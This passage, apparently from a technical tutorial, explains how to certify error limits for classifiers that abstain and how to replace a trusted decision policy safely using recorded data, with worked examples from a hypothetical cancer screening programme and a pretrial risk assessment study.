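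To compute this ratio, the engineer needs examples of the unfamiliar cases or a good description of them. A clinic can collect some images from a new scanner before putting it into use, but it can't collect examples of a fault that nobody has foreseen. The constraint also assumes that a person would handle unfamiliar cases more safely than the system, and radiologists who have never worked with the new scanner may need practice before that is true.

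## Certified limits on the error of the cases a system keeps

The rules for abstaining and deferring rely on estimated probabilities, which an overconfident model gets wrong. An operator can still limit the error on the cases the system keeps by checking its answers on a sample and computing a certificate. A certificate is a statement, proved from a finite sample under stated assumptions, that a risk does not exceed a limit, either on average or with a given probability. It holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, but the system can then keep fewer cases.

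### Why a good test score is not enough

Suppose the model in the hypothetical screening programme makes 5 errors on 500 test scans that it would keep. Its observed error rate is 1%, but a model with a true error rate of 2% would do at least this well in about one in fifteen such tests.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores makes the problem worse. If 20 thresholds all have a true selective risk of 2% and each is tested on its own 500 kept scans, the chance that at least one shows an error rate of 1% or less is about 74%, and an engineer would pick that one. In practice, engineers test all the thresholds on the same scans, so the results are correlated and the chance is smaller, but the chosen threshold's measured error rate still tends to be lower than its true selective risk.

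### Building a certificate

The operator first holds back calibration data, which are labelled cases not used for training. Before looking at the model's errors on these cases, the operator writes down the candidate thresholds, the error limit $\alpha$, and the acceptable chance $\delta$ of issuing a wrong certificate.

The next step is to bound the error rate at each threshold. If the model keeps $m$ calibration cases and errs on $k$ of them, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, find the upper bound $b$ by solving

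$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

The bound $b$ is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors equals $\delta$. At any higher rate, that chance is less than $\delta$. For 5 errors in 500 kept cases and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is about 2.1%.

If the model makes no errors on the kept cases, the equation becomes $(1-b)^m=\delta$. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% then requires 299 kept cases, or 473 if the model makes one error. A system that keeps half of its cases needs about 600 labelled cases to get 299. To pass reliably, the model's true error rate must also be well below the limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of making no errors on 299 cases.

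These figures are for one threshold. With 20, there are 20 chances for a bad threshold to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds, so each of the 20 has to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance that any bad threshold passes is then at most 5% in total. Certifying a 1% error limit then takes 597 error-free cases. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds, so 400 thresholds would take 895 cases.

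Finally, the operator chooses the threshold with the highest coverage among those that pass. If none passes, the result is "infeasible".

Suppose the programme holds back 2,000 labelled scans, 500 from each group, and the model makes exactly the expected number of errors on them.

| Groups kept | Kept scans | Errors | Observed error rate | 95% bound, one threshold | 95% bound, corrected for four |
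|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| A, B | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| A, B, C | 1,500 | 85 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| A, B, C, D | 2,000 | 210 | 10.5% | 11.7% | 12.1% |

With a limit of 6%, the programme can keep groups A and B. The true selective risk with C included is 5.7%, which is also within the limit, but 1,500 scans are too few to prove it. Coverage therefore drops from 75% to 50%. Even without the correction, certifying all three groups would take about 14,000 kept scans, which means labelling almost twice as many scans as the programme reads in a year.

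With a limit of 2%, the result is "infeasible", although the model's true error rate on group A is only 1%. This result means only that the calibration data cannot rule out a violation. The director can collect more labels, improve the model or have people read every scan. But the correction would be invalid if the director added thresholds or adjusted the model after seeing these errors, then tested again on the same scans.

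### Testing fewer thresholds

Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce the number of tests with a binary search. Their algorithm sorts the calibration cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. It then tries a laxer threshold if that one passes, or a stricter one if it fails. With 25,000 cases this takes 15 tests, so each test gets $\delta/15$.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the procedure to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 25,000 calibration images and $\delta = 0.1\%$. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the model's five best guesses. With the error limit set at 2%, the ResNet-50 network kept 59% of the test images and erred on 1.9% of them. An older network, VGG-16, kept 54%. When only the best guess counted, ResNet-50 kept 26% under the same limit. In all 38 results that they tabulate across three datasets, the test error stayed below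 the certified bound. The networks are now out of date, but the procedure works with any classifier.

Their proof, which they only sketch, has a weak point. It treats each tested threshold as if it were fixed in advance, but the search takes its thresholds from the calibration cases and uses each result to choose the next test.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this difficulty by fixing the list of thresholds first. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit. The p-value is small if so few errors would be unlikely under that hypothesis. A threshold passes if its p-value is small enough to reject the hypothesis after any correction that limits the chance of even one false pass to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold that passes has a risk within the limit. The operator can therefore choose among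 them by any other criterion, such as coverage, measured on the same calibration data.

Bonferroni is one such correction, but fixed-sequence testing often gives more coverage. The operator orders the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, usually from strictest to laxest, then tests each at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can issue a wrong certificate only if it passes the first threshold in the list that breaks the limit. The chance of passing that single test is at most $\delta$, so no correction is necessary. If the programme's limit were 3.6%, fixed-sequence testing would certify groups A and B together, with a bound of 3.5%, whereas Bonferroni would certify only A because its bound for the two groups is 3.8%.

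The first threshold tested has to keep enough calibration cases. If the strictest threshold comes first and keeps only 40 calibration scans, the upper bound on the error rate is 7.2% even when none of those scans is an error. Under a 6% limit, the first test then fails and the procedure stops without certifying any threshold. In their ImageNet experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that kept fewer than 25 images.

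Their method can also enforce several limits together. A clinic could set one limit for missed tumours and another for false alarms, and a threshold would pass only if it passed the tests for both. The combined p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

### When a stricter setting always lowers the loss

For some losses, the search needs no correction. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. An uncertain model might return "cyst or tumour", and a doctor would then choose between them. Adding labels to a set never increases the loss from leaving out the right one. The loss can reflect severity. In one of the paper's examples, the loss for leaving out a stroke is a thousand times the loss for leaving out a normal result.

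Let $\lambda$ be the setting that controls the size of the sets. The procedure picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which the upper bound is below the limit at that value and at every larger one. Because the true risk only falls as $\lambda$ grows, it crosses the limit at a single point $\lambda^*$ and exceeds the limit only below that point. To choose a value below $\lambda^*$, the procedure must have found an upper bound below the limit at $\lambda^*$, where the true risk equals the limit. That bound would have to be wrong, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, however many settings the search covers.

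The type of bound matters a great deal. The simplest one, from Hoeffding's inequality, adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the average loss on $n$ calibration cases. For 5 errors in 500 it gives 6.5%, compared with 2.1% from the exact binomial calculation. Bates and colleagues show it only as an illustration. They recommend the binomial bound for yes-or-no losses, and for other bounded losses one that becomes tighter when the losses vary little.

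### On average or with high probability

The certificates so far hold with high probability for the calibration sample the operator drew. Conformal risk control instead limits the expected loss on a new case, averaged over calibration samples. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) builds on this framework.

The argument rests on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration cases and future cases could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. Take $m$ calibration cases and one new case. The new one is equally likely to be any of the $m+1$, so its expected loss equals the average over all of them. Its own loss $L_{m+1}$ is unknown, but if losses lie between 0 and 1, the operator can assume the worst and count it as 1. The rule is to choose the laxest setting for which

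$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i + 1 \;\le\; \alpha\,(m+1).$$

As with prediction sets, the proof requires the loss to fall as the setting becomes stricter.

For 499 cases and a limit of 2%, the right side is 10, so the calibration sample may contain up to 9 errors. The binomial test at 95% confidence allows only 4. The first rule allows more errors because its guarantee is weaker. A model with a true error rate of 2% would make 9 or fewer errors on a sample of this size about 46% of the time.

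If 100 hospitals use the same model on similar patients, each with its own calibration sample, then under the high-probability guarantee the expected number whose true risk exceeds 2% is at most five. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a violation requires an unlucky calibration sample. The guarantee does not limit how far a hospital's risk can exceed 2%. Under the average guarantee, the expected risk across the hospitals is at most 2%, but half could have a risk of 1% and half a risk of 3%.

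A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year depends on a single sample, so it needs an error limit that holds with high probability. An insurer that pays for errors at 100 such hospitals might reasonably accept a limit that holds on average, which permits higher coverage with the same data.

Certified limits can fail as often as $\delta$ allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a system on CIFAR-10 that had to meet two limits, one on how often it rejected ordinary images as unfamiliar and one on how often its answer left out the right label. With $\delta = 10\%$, one of their testing procedures broke the limits in 10% of the random splits of the data. An operator should therefore choose a $\delta$ that the institution could accept as an actual failure rate.

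### The difficulty with selective risk

Ordinary risk averages the loss over a fixed number of calibration cases, while selective risk averages it over only the cases kept, whose number varies with the threshold and the sample. For yes-or-no errors and a threshold fixed in advance, the binomial bound still applies directly, because the kept calibration cases are a random sample of the cases the system will keep in use. *Learn then Test* uses the bound this way.

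Selective risk can also rise when the threshold becomes stricter. Suppose the model is wrongly confident about scans from a new scanner. A lax threshold keeps 1,000 scans, 30 of them misread. A strict one keeps 100, including 10 misread scans from the new scanner. Errors fall from 30 to 10, but selective risk rises from 3% to 10%. The arguments used for prediction sets and conformal risk control both fail here, because the risk may cross the limit at more than one threshold.

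Operators could avoid both problems by counting errors as a share of all cases, as Chow did. The denominator is then fixed, and a stricter threshold can never raise the share. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call this share the marginal deployment risk and recommend it when there is a fixed limit on total harm. However, it is a poor guide to the quality of the answers. A system that kept 100 of 10,000 scans and misread all 100 would have a marginal risk of only 1%.

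Xu and colleagues adapt conformal risk control to the kept cases. If the operator sets the abstention threshold from the calibration cases alone and then applies it to a new case, the kept cases are no longer exchangeable, because the new case did not help set the threshold. Their method, SCRC-T, also uses the new case's confidence score, which is available before its label, to set the threshold. All cases are then treated the same way, so the kept ones remain exchangeable and conformal risk control applies to them as usual. The expected loss on a kept case is at most $\alpha$, and coverage is at least a chosen minimum.

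This version requires at least 99 kept calibration cases for a limit of 1%, compared with 299 for a high-probability certificate at 95% confidence. But the system has to recompute its thresholds for every new case. A second version, SCRC-I, reuses the same thresholds and has a high-probability guarantee. Xu and colleagues report that the two performed almost identically on two benchmark datasets, with SCRC-I slightly more cautious. Both return sets of labels and limit the loss by enlarging the sets, so they don't directly suit a system that must give one answer.

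Bai and Jin use e-values, which also allow losses that are not simply right or wrong, such as the money spent on a drug candidate that turns out not to work. For each new case they compute a non-negative number $V$ from its score and the calibration data, such that

$$E[L\,V]\le 1,$$

where $L$ is the unknown loss from trusting the model on that case. To limit the marginal risk, the system can keep the case when $V \ge 1/\alpha$. On every kept case $\alpha V$ is at least 1, so the expected loss from kept cases is at most $\alpha E[L\,V]$, which is at most $\alpha$. The proof needs only exchangeable data.

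A second version of the method decides on a batch of cases together. It calculates the average loss per kept case in each batch, counting a batch with no kept cases as zero, and limits the average of these values over batches. A system could keep nothing in nine batches, err on half of its answers in the tenth, and satisfy a 5% limit. An operator who wants at most 5% of the answers to be wrong therefore also needs to check how often the system keeps anything.

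### Certifying risk and coverage together

Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, simultaneously certify with high probability that selective risk is at most $\alpha$, coverage is at least a stated floor, and utility is at least a lower bound. Utility is the value of the answered cases minus the penalty for abstentions.

They remove the random denominator by multiplying it out. Let $A$ be 1 if the system keeps a case and 0 otherwise. As long as the system keeps some cases, selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

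$$E[A\,(L-\alpha)]\le 0 .$$

With a 6% limit, each error on a kept scan adds 0.94 to the total, each correct answer subtracts 0.06, and an abstention adds nothing. In the table above, keeping A, B and C gives a total of 85 × 0.94 − 1,415 × 0.06, or −5. Keeping only A and B gives −35, which leaves a larger margin for chance variation in the sample. Every calibration case now counts towards an ordinary average, whether or not the system kept it.

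Yu and Liu bound this average with an empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the data. Abstentions contribute zeros, so the variance is small when coverage is low. As a result, the main part of the safety margin scales as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\pi$ is the coverage floor, instead of $1/\pi$ as in a standard construction from Hoeffding's inequality. Lowering the floor from 4% to 1% therefore doubles this part instead of quadrupling it. They bound coverage separately with a binomial bound. The procedure corrects for all the combinations of settings it tries and returns "infeasible" if none passes.

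On ImageNet, they certified a selective risk of 5% with 33,000 images, 35 combinations of settings and a coverage floor of 1%. The highest certified coverage was 27.5%, 80.5% and 82.9% for three networks of increasing accuracy. The standard Hoeffding construction certified nothing, but this comparison overstates the new method's advantage. A better Hoeffding bound, which uses the measured coverage in place of the floor, reached the same three maxima. The new method certified more combinations than that bound did, 21 instead of 7 for the least accurate network and 33 instead of 27 for the other two. It is therefore more useful for certifying low-coverage settings than for reaching the highest coverage.

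The result on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, was clearer. The model labels every pixel, and the loss is the share it labels wrongly. With 4,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the certificate was feasible in 29 of 30 random splits, with a median coverage of 22.1%. The Hoeffding bounds certified nothing in any split. The losses on the kept images varied little, and a variance-based bound does best under that condition.

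On ADE20K, another set of images with labelled regions, the method did worse than a simpler Hoeffding bound, by 4.3 percentage points with one model and 10.7 with another. Here the loss was yes-or-no and so varied more, and there were only 1,500 calibration images. Yu and Liu's theorem requires at least

$$n \ge \frac{32\,\ln(32N/\delta)}{\pi},$$

where $N$ is the number of combinations. For their settings this comes to about 2,712 images, so the ADE20K figures are a stress test and carry no guarantee.

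Certifying coverage and utility as well as selective risk widens the certificate's margin for selective risk. On ImageNet, that margin was 1.5 to 1.6 times as wide as that of a Bernstein bound computed on the kept images alone. An operator who doesn't need to certify coverage or utility could use the Bernstein bound.

### What the proofs assume

All these proofs require calibration cases that resemble future ones. Conformal risk control and the e-value methods assume exchangeability, while the binomial bounds make the stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from the same population. Five scans from each of 100 patients are not 500 independent cases, because a model that misreads one scan of a patient will probably misread the others. A certificate that treats them as independent would be too optimistic. If the population changes after calibration, the proof no longer applies,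 and the operator needs a method designed for such shifts.

Bates and colleagues point out that the calibration cases have to match future cases, but the model's training data can come from anywhere. A hospital can therefore buy a model trained in another country and certify it on its own patients.

The proofs also assume that the calibration labels are correct. In screening, the label may be a radiologist's reading. If the model learned from similar readings, it may miss the same faint tumours as the radiologist, and the calibration will count those misses as correct answers. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up would give better labels, but both take time and money. Random label mistakes are less dangerous because they mostly turn right answers into apparent errors, which makes the certificate more conservative.

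The third assumption is that the model, the confidence score and the list of thresholds stay fixed while the operator computes the certificate. When Yu and Liu deliberately let information from the certification data leak into these choices in a simulation, the resulting policies broke the limits in 24.8% of 1,000 trials, although $\delta$ was 10%. Retraining the model later has a similar effect, because the certificate applies only to the version the operator tested. A hospital whose supplier updates the model every month would need new calibration data every month, or a correction that covers all the updates.

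### Groups, single cases and the people who take the rest

Even when every assumption holds, the limit applies only to the average over the kept cases, so patients in group B face an error rate of 4% under a certified limit of 3.5%. Certifying each group separately would require enough kept calibration cases from each one, which small groups may never supply. The limit also does not give the chance of error for a particular scan, and some kept scans may be nearly certain to be misread if such scans are rare enough.

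A certificate on selective risk also does not cover the cases the system hands over, so it would not change even if the radiologists misread half of them.

The programme could instead certify team error by having radiologists read the deferred calibration scans. Team error has a fixed denominator, but it can rise or fall as the threshold changes, so the operator still has to correct for searching over thresholds or test them in a fixed order. The policy that keeps A and B has a team error of 10%, so it and the radiologists would make about 200 errors on 2,000 calibration scans, which gives a 95% bound of 11.2% for a single threshold. That bound holds in use only if the radiologists read deferred scans as accurately as they did during calibration.

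## Replacing a trusted policy using recorded data

An operator can test any threshold for reading scans on the same stored cases, because a tumour is there whether or not the model detects it. Treatments are harder to test because a clinic's records show what happened after the treatment each patient received, but not what would have happened to that patient under a different one.

An organisation may want to replace its baseline policy, the one it already uses and trusts, with a policy learned from its records. The learned policy will take some actions more often than the baseline did, so the baseline's error rate does not apply to it. The organisation has to estimate the new policy's risk before using it.

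### Reweighting old records

Some patients in the invented screening programme have borderline scans. The baseline policy sends 20% of them, chosen at random, for a biopsy and the rest for a second scan in six months. The programme counts a loss of 1 for each patient who needs emergency treatment within a year.

| Action | Patients | Emergencies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 200 | 24 | 12% |
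| Second scan | 800 | 16 | 2% |

The baseline's risk is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. A new policy would send 60% of the patients for a biopsy, since biopsies find cancers sooner.

Let $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the baseline takes action $a$ on case $x$, and $\pi(a \mid x)$ the same probability for the new policy. Let $p(x)$ be how common the case is and $\ell(x,a)$ the expected loss. Multiplying and dividing by $\pi_0$ gives

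$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\ell(x,a) \;=\; \sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\ell(x,a).$$

The left side is the new policy's risk. The right side is an average over the baseline's actions, with each loss multiplied by the new policy's probability of that action divided by the baseline's. The programme can therefore estimate the new policy's risk from the old records, a method called importance weighting. A biopsy gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a second scan gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the estimated risk is (24 × 3 + 16 × 0.5)/1,000 = 8%.

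The estimate becomes noisy when the baseline rarely took an action that the new policy often takes. If only ten of the patients (1%) had received a biopsy, each would get a weight of 60, and one more emergency among them would raise the estimate by six percentage points. If no patients had received one, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

The programme also needs the baseline's probabilities, and has to estimate them if doctors chose the treatments themselves. Sawarni and colleagues then add a model that predicts outcomes. The extra error depends on the product of this model's error and the error in the estimated probabilities, so both can be fairly rough. But the records must contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. If doctors spared frail patients the biopsy without recording their frailty, the reweighted records will make biopsies look too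 safe.

### Choosing among several candidates

Suppose the programme compares ten new policies, all with a true risk of 6%, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will be about 4.5% on average, because choosing the lowest favours underestimates, as it does with thresholds. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) links this to the "optimizer's curse" of decision theory. It adds that the effect compounds over several rounds of learning, because each round moves the policy towards actions with fewer records and larger errors.

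One remedy is to choose a candidate policy using one part of the records and test it on the rest. The organisation adopts the candidate only if a confidence bound shows that it beats the baseline, and otherwise keeps the baseline. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used this approach in 2015 and called it high-confidence policy improvement.

Another remedy is to use all the records and widen the bound to account for the selection. With ten candidates and normally distributed errors, a 95% bound must be about 2.6 percentage points above the lowest estimate, compared with 1.6 for a single candidate.

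Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, work out what such a bound is worth to someone who has a default action with a known loss $C$. They consider a certificate $R$ that is at least as large as the recommended action's true loss with probability $1-\alpha$. The decision-maker adopts the recommendation only if $R \le C$. When the certificate is right, adopting can't be worse than the default. When it is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$, the loss can rise from $C$ to at most 1. The expected loss is therefore at most

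$$C + \alpha(1-C).$$

For the programme, with a default loss of 4% and $\alpha = 5\%$, this comes to 8.8%, more than twice the default. Keeping the worst case below 4.5% would require an $\alpha$ of about 0.5%. These figures are pessimistic because they assume every patient has an emergency whenever the certificate fails, but they still show that 95% confidence can be weak protection when the baseline's risk is low.

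Andrews and Chen also prove that no certificate of this kind beats computing a confidence set for the unknown quantities and then choosing the action with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. If some candidates' estimates are noisier than others, this means picking the candidate with the lowest upper bound on loss, which may not have the lowest estimated loss. When losses are in money, an analyst can back a certificate by selling insurance against its failure at a premium of $\alpha$ per unit of cover.

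### Conformal policy control

Instead of accepting or rejecting a new policy as a whole, an organisation can move part of the way towards it. Conformal policy control uses the old records to decide how far. It needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose true risk is already within the limit $\alpha$, and an optimised policy $\pi$, which can come from any training method. Prinster and colleagues blend the two by capping their likelihood ratio, $\pi/\pi_0$, at a value $\beta$:

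$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\big(\pi(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the system rescales the capped values to add up to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the programme's capped values are 0.2 for a biopsy and 0.4 for a second scan, which rescale to one third and two thirds. A low enough cap reproduces the safe policy, and a high enough cap the optimised policy.

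The next step is to choose the cap. For each value of $\beta$, the method reweights the safe policy's records to match the blend. It then adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and the largest possible weight, as conformal risk control does for the unknown new case. Suppose the programme's limit is 6%.

| Cap $\beta$ | Share sent for biopsy | Estimated risk | Risk with the worst case added |
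|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 1.2 | 37.5% | 5.8% | 5.9% |
| 1.5 | 43% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 3.0 | 60% | 8.0% | 8.3% |

The search tests caps from lowest to highest and stops at the first one that fails, so the programme would use 1.2, the last cap that passed. Unlike the losses in standard conformal risk control, a policy's risk may rise and fall as the cap changes. Starting from the lowest, safest cap ensures that every cap up to the chosen one has passed.

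A system that writes text or designs proteins has too many possible actions to rescale all their probabilities. It can instead use rejection sampling, where it draws an action from the optimised policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi)$, and draws again if the action is rejected. With a cap of 1.2, the programme would accept 40% of the proposed biopsies and all the proposed second scans. Out of 100 proposals, it would accept 24 biopsies and 40 scans, so biopsies would again make up 37.5% of the accepted actions. At low caps, drawing from the safe policy is more efficient.

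If losses lie between 0 and $B$, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the average relative change in the cap when one record replaces another. If $\epsilon$ is 1% and $B$ is 1, a limit of 6% becomes a guarantee of about 6.9%. This holds only on average over patients and calibration samples, and it requires exact weights. Calculating these after several rounds means summing over every possible order of the records, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the earlier policies by a single mixture. The proof does not strictly cover this approximation.

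The method works because both policies' probabilities are known, so it can correct exactly for the change in the system's own behaviour. If the environment changes, for example because the patients get older or a less experienced team takes over the biopsies, the old losses no longer apply and the method can't correct for that. Prinster and colleagues therefore assume a stationary environment and suggest recalibrating when the mix of cases starts to shift.

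### Three experiments

Two of the three main experiments in Prinster and colleagues' paper cap a policy. The third tests the safe-to-aggressive search on its own, using a threshold that removes doubtful claims from medical answers. The data came from a collection of about 4,850 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, wrote the answers and later checked each claim against a reference answer. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false, which can rise when a stricter threshold removes a true claim.

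For each of 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, the loss averaged over 25 random splits stayed at or below that limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as *Learn then Test* and a version of conformal risk control adapted to such losses. Part of its advantage over *Learn then Test* comes from guaranteeing the limit only on average.

In the active-learning experiment, a model chose its own training data from datasets on robot arms, aerofoil noise and medical spending. It started with 48 records and picked ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was least certain about. The researchers marked unusual records as likely to be infeasible and capped infeasible picks at 20%. The capped policy stayed within the limit while its prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the uncapped policy. However, infeasible records had noisier labels by design, so avoiding them was likely to improve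 accuracy.

The last experiment imitated protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic function scored them. Without a limit on the share of infeasible proposals, that share soon rose above 80%. With limits somewhat above 60%, the search was more stable and found slightly better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer tests. A laboratory might accept a failure rate of 60% if each failure only wastes a test, but a clinic could not. None of the three experiments involved decisions about real patients.

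### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Recorded data is often not enough to tell which of several policies is best. Sawarni and colleagues use the disagreements between these policies to decide where to abstain. Their algorithm splits the records in half. It uses the first half to estimate the value of every policy in a chosen class, such as shallow decision trees, and keeps those it can't reliably distinguish from the policy with the highest estimate. It then changes each policy it kept to abstain wherever that policy disagrees with the top-scoring one. It uses the second half to pick the abstaining policy with the highest estimated value, counting the bonus $p$ for each abstention.

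Regret here is the value of the best policy in the class that never abstains, minus the value of the learned policy with its bonuses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most a constant times

$$\frac{d\log(n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{p\,n\,\kappa^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $d$ measures how complex the class of policies is, and $\kappa$ is a lower limit on the probability with which the old policy chose each treatment. Apart from the logarithm, the bound shrinks as $1/n$. Without abstention, regret generally shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times as many records reduce it tenfold instead of about a hundredfold. The improvement comes from close cases. It takes a great deal of data to find the better of two nearly equal treatments, and the bonus makes it unnecessary to try.

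The bonus, which is added to the average outcome of the two treatments, is a strong assumption. Suppose 65% of a group of patients would recover with one treatment and 66% with the other, and the bonus $p$ is 0.05. Abstaining counts as a recovery rate of 70.5%, which is better than either treatment. A doctor who can only choose between the same two treatments can't achieve that, however skilled. The clinic would need a third option, such as another test, or some other benefit from waiting. If a coin toss decides the abstained cases, the bonus is zero and the regret bound goes back to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

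Sawarni and colleagues also interpret the bonus as a hedge against outdated records, a reading that does not require abstention as a third option. Suppose the true outcomes may differ from the recorded ones by up to a certain distance. Maximising the value with a bonus of half that distance, then replacing each abstention with a coin toss, gives the policy with the best worst case.

To improve on a baseline, the algorithm replaces every abstention with the baseline's action. SPIBB, a related method from Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes (2019), falls back on the baseline where confidence in the learned policy is low. High-confidence policy improvement, by contrast, adopts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. Sawarni and colleagues combine the two approaches by building a candidate for each of several bonuses, testing the candidates on separate records, and adopting the first that passes.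 Where a candidate copies the baseline, the estimated difference between them is zero, so those cases add no noise to the test.

In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method stayed within its 5% limit on the chance of adopting a worse policy. It found improvements more often than two versions of high-confidence policy improvement when there were at least 1,000 records, but with 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better. The test uses a normal approximation, so its error rate is not guaranteed for small samples.

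### When the baseline follows a fixed rule

Many public bodies use fixed rules because people can check them. A fixed rule always takes the same action on the same kind of case, so the records contain no examples of the alternative and importance weighting fails. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) studied such a rule in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment advises judges on whether to release people awaiting trial. One part of it adds up points and flags anyone with four or more as a risk for new violent crime.

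Let $m$ be a possible description of how outcomes depend on the action and the case. The records determine $m$ for the actions that the rule took. For the others, the researchers assume that outcomes follow a limited pattern, and they consider the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all descriptions that fit both the records and the assumption. They then choose the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\;\big\{V(\pi,m)-V(\pi_0)\big\},$$

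where $V$ is the expected benefit and $\pi_0$ the existing rule. Keeping the existing rule always scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero even in the worst case. If the assumption is right, it is no worse than the old rule. With limited data, $\mathcal{M}$ also has to include every description within a confidence band, and the guarantee becomes a matter of probability.

The data came from an experiment with one judge and 1,891 cases. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 cases. The points still determined the flag. The researchers assumed the effect of each action changes only gradually from one point total to the next. The largest change between neighbouring totals was 1.6 percentage points for people without a flag and 43.3 for people with one. They multiplied these changes by a safety factor between 1 and 10.

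With a factor of 3, the effect of not flagging someone with five points can differ from the effect at three points by at most 9.6 percentage points, which is a usable limit. For flagging, the allowed difference is about 130 percentage points per step, so the records provide practically no information about the effect of flagging people with fewer than four points.

The chosen threshold also depends on how bad a violent crime is considered to be compared with a flag. When a violent crime was treated as up to 7 times as bad, the method raised the threshold from four points to at least six, even with a safety factor of 10. When it was treated as at least 13 times as bad, the method kept the old threshold with a safety factor of 3. A threshold of six would reduce the number of people flagged by 95%. For people with more than four points, showing the judge the assessment increased cash bail decisions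 by over 30 percentage points, but there was no matching fall in violent crime among those with five points.

This result uses an 80% confidence band, a lenient standard for a change of this size. It also assigns a cost to the flag but not to the detention that may follow. When Ben-Michael and colleagues included the cost of the judge's decisions, the estimates became too uncertain to support any change.

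The method found no reliable improvement for the scores that predict missed court dates and new crimes, or for the overall bail recommendation. Each score has only six levels, which leaves little to extrapolate from. For the bail recommendation, only three cases combined advice to require cash bail with a new-crime score of 3.

### The risk of keeping a poor baseline

These methods keep the baseline unless the evidence for the new policy is strong, even when the baseline is bad. Suppose that under another policy for the screening programme, every borderline patient comes back for a second scan. This policy's true risk is 2%, half the baseline's. With 1,000 records, a 95% test would almost certainly detect the improvement. With 200, the test would fail to detect it about 44% of the time, and the programme would keep using a policy that causes twice as many emergencies.

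More records solve that problem when the baseline chooses partly at random, but they may not under a fixed rule, because they only add examples of the same actions. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the gap between their policy and the best one may not close, however much data is collected. They acknowledge a "strong bias toward the status quo" and warn that a lack of evidence for change doesn't make the existing rule desirable. The guarantee also depends on costs the policymaker chooses, which people detained before trial might weigh quite differently.

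Conformal policy control avoids part of the problem by using an absolute limit. A baseline with a risk of 8% doesn't qualify as safe under a 6% limit, so the programme can't use it as justification. But Prinster and colleagues let users choose any limit they are willing to accept, so a director could raise it to 8% and get a valid guarantee without making patients any safer.

An organisation could instead use minimax regret, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best policy. This counts missed improvements as losses, but the new policy may turn out worse than the old one. That risk seems reasonable when the old policy is known to do harm, and hard to defend when it works well and the alternatives are untested.

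The objection is therefore most serious for fixed rules with little evidence in their favour, where "no safe improvement found" may mean only that nobody has tried anything else. The organisation can try alternatives by choosing at random in a small share of cases where both options seem acceptable. Importance weighting would then work on the new records, but collecting them would mean giving some people the worse option.

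## Exploring without unacceptable harm

Records alone can't show how well an untried treatment works. If a system in the invented screening programme always abstains or leaves the follow-up to the radiologists, it collects data only on the results of their choices. After ten thousand patients, it would have no more data on any alternative than it did at the start.

A system that learns while in use has to try alternatives on some patients, and it has to decide when to do so and how much harm to allow.

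### Ordinary exploration

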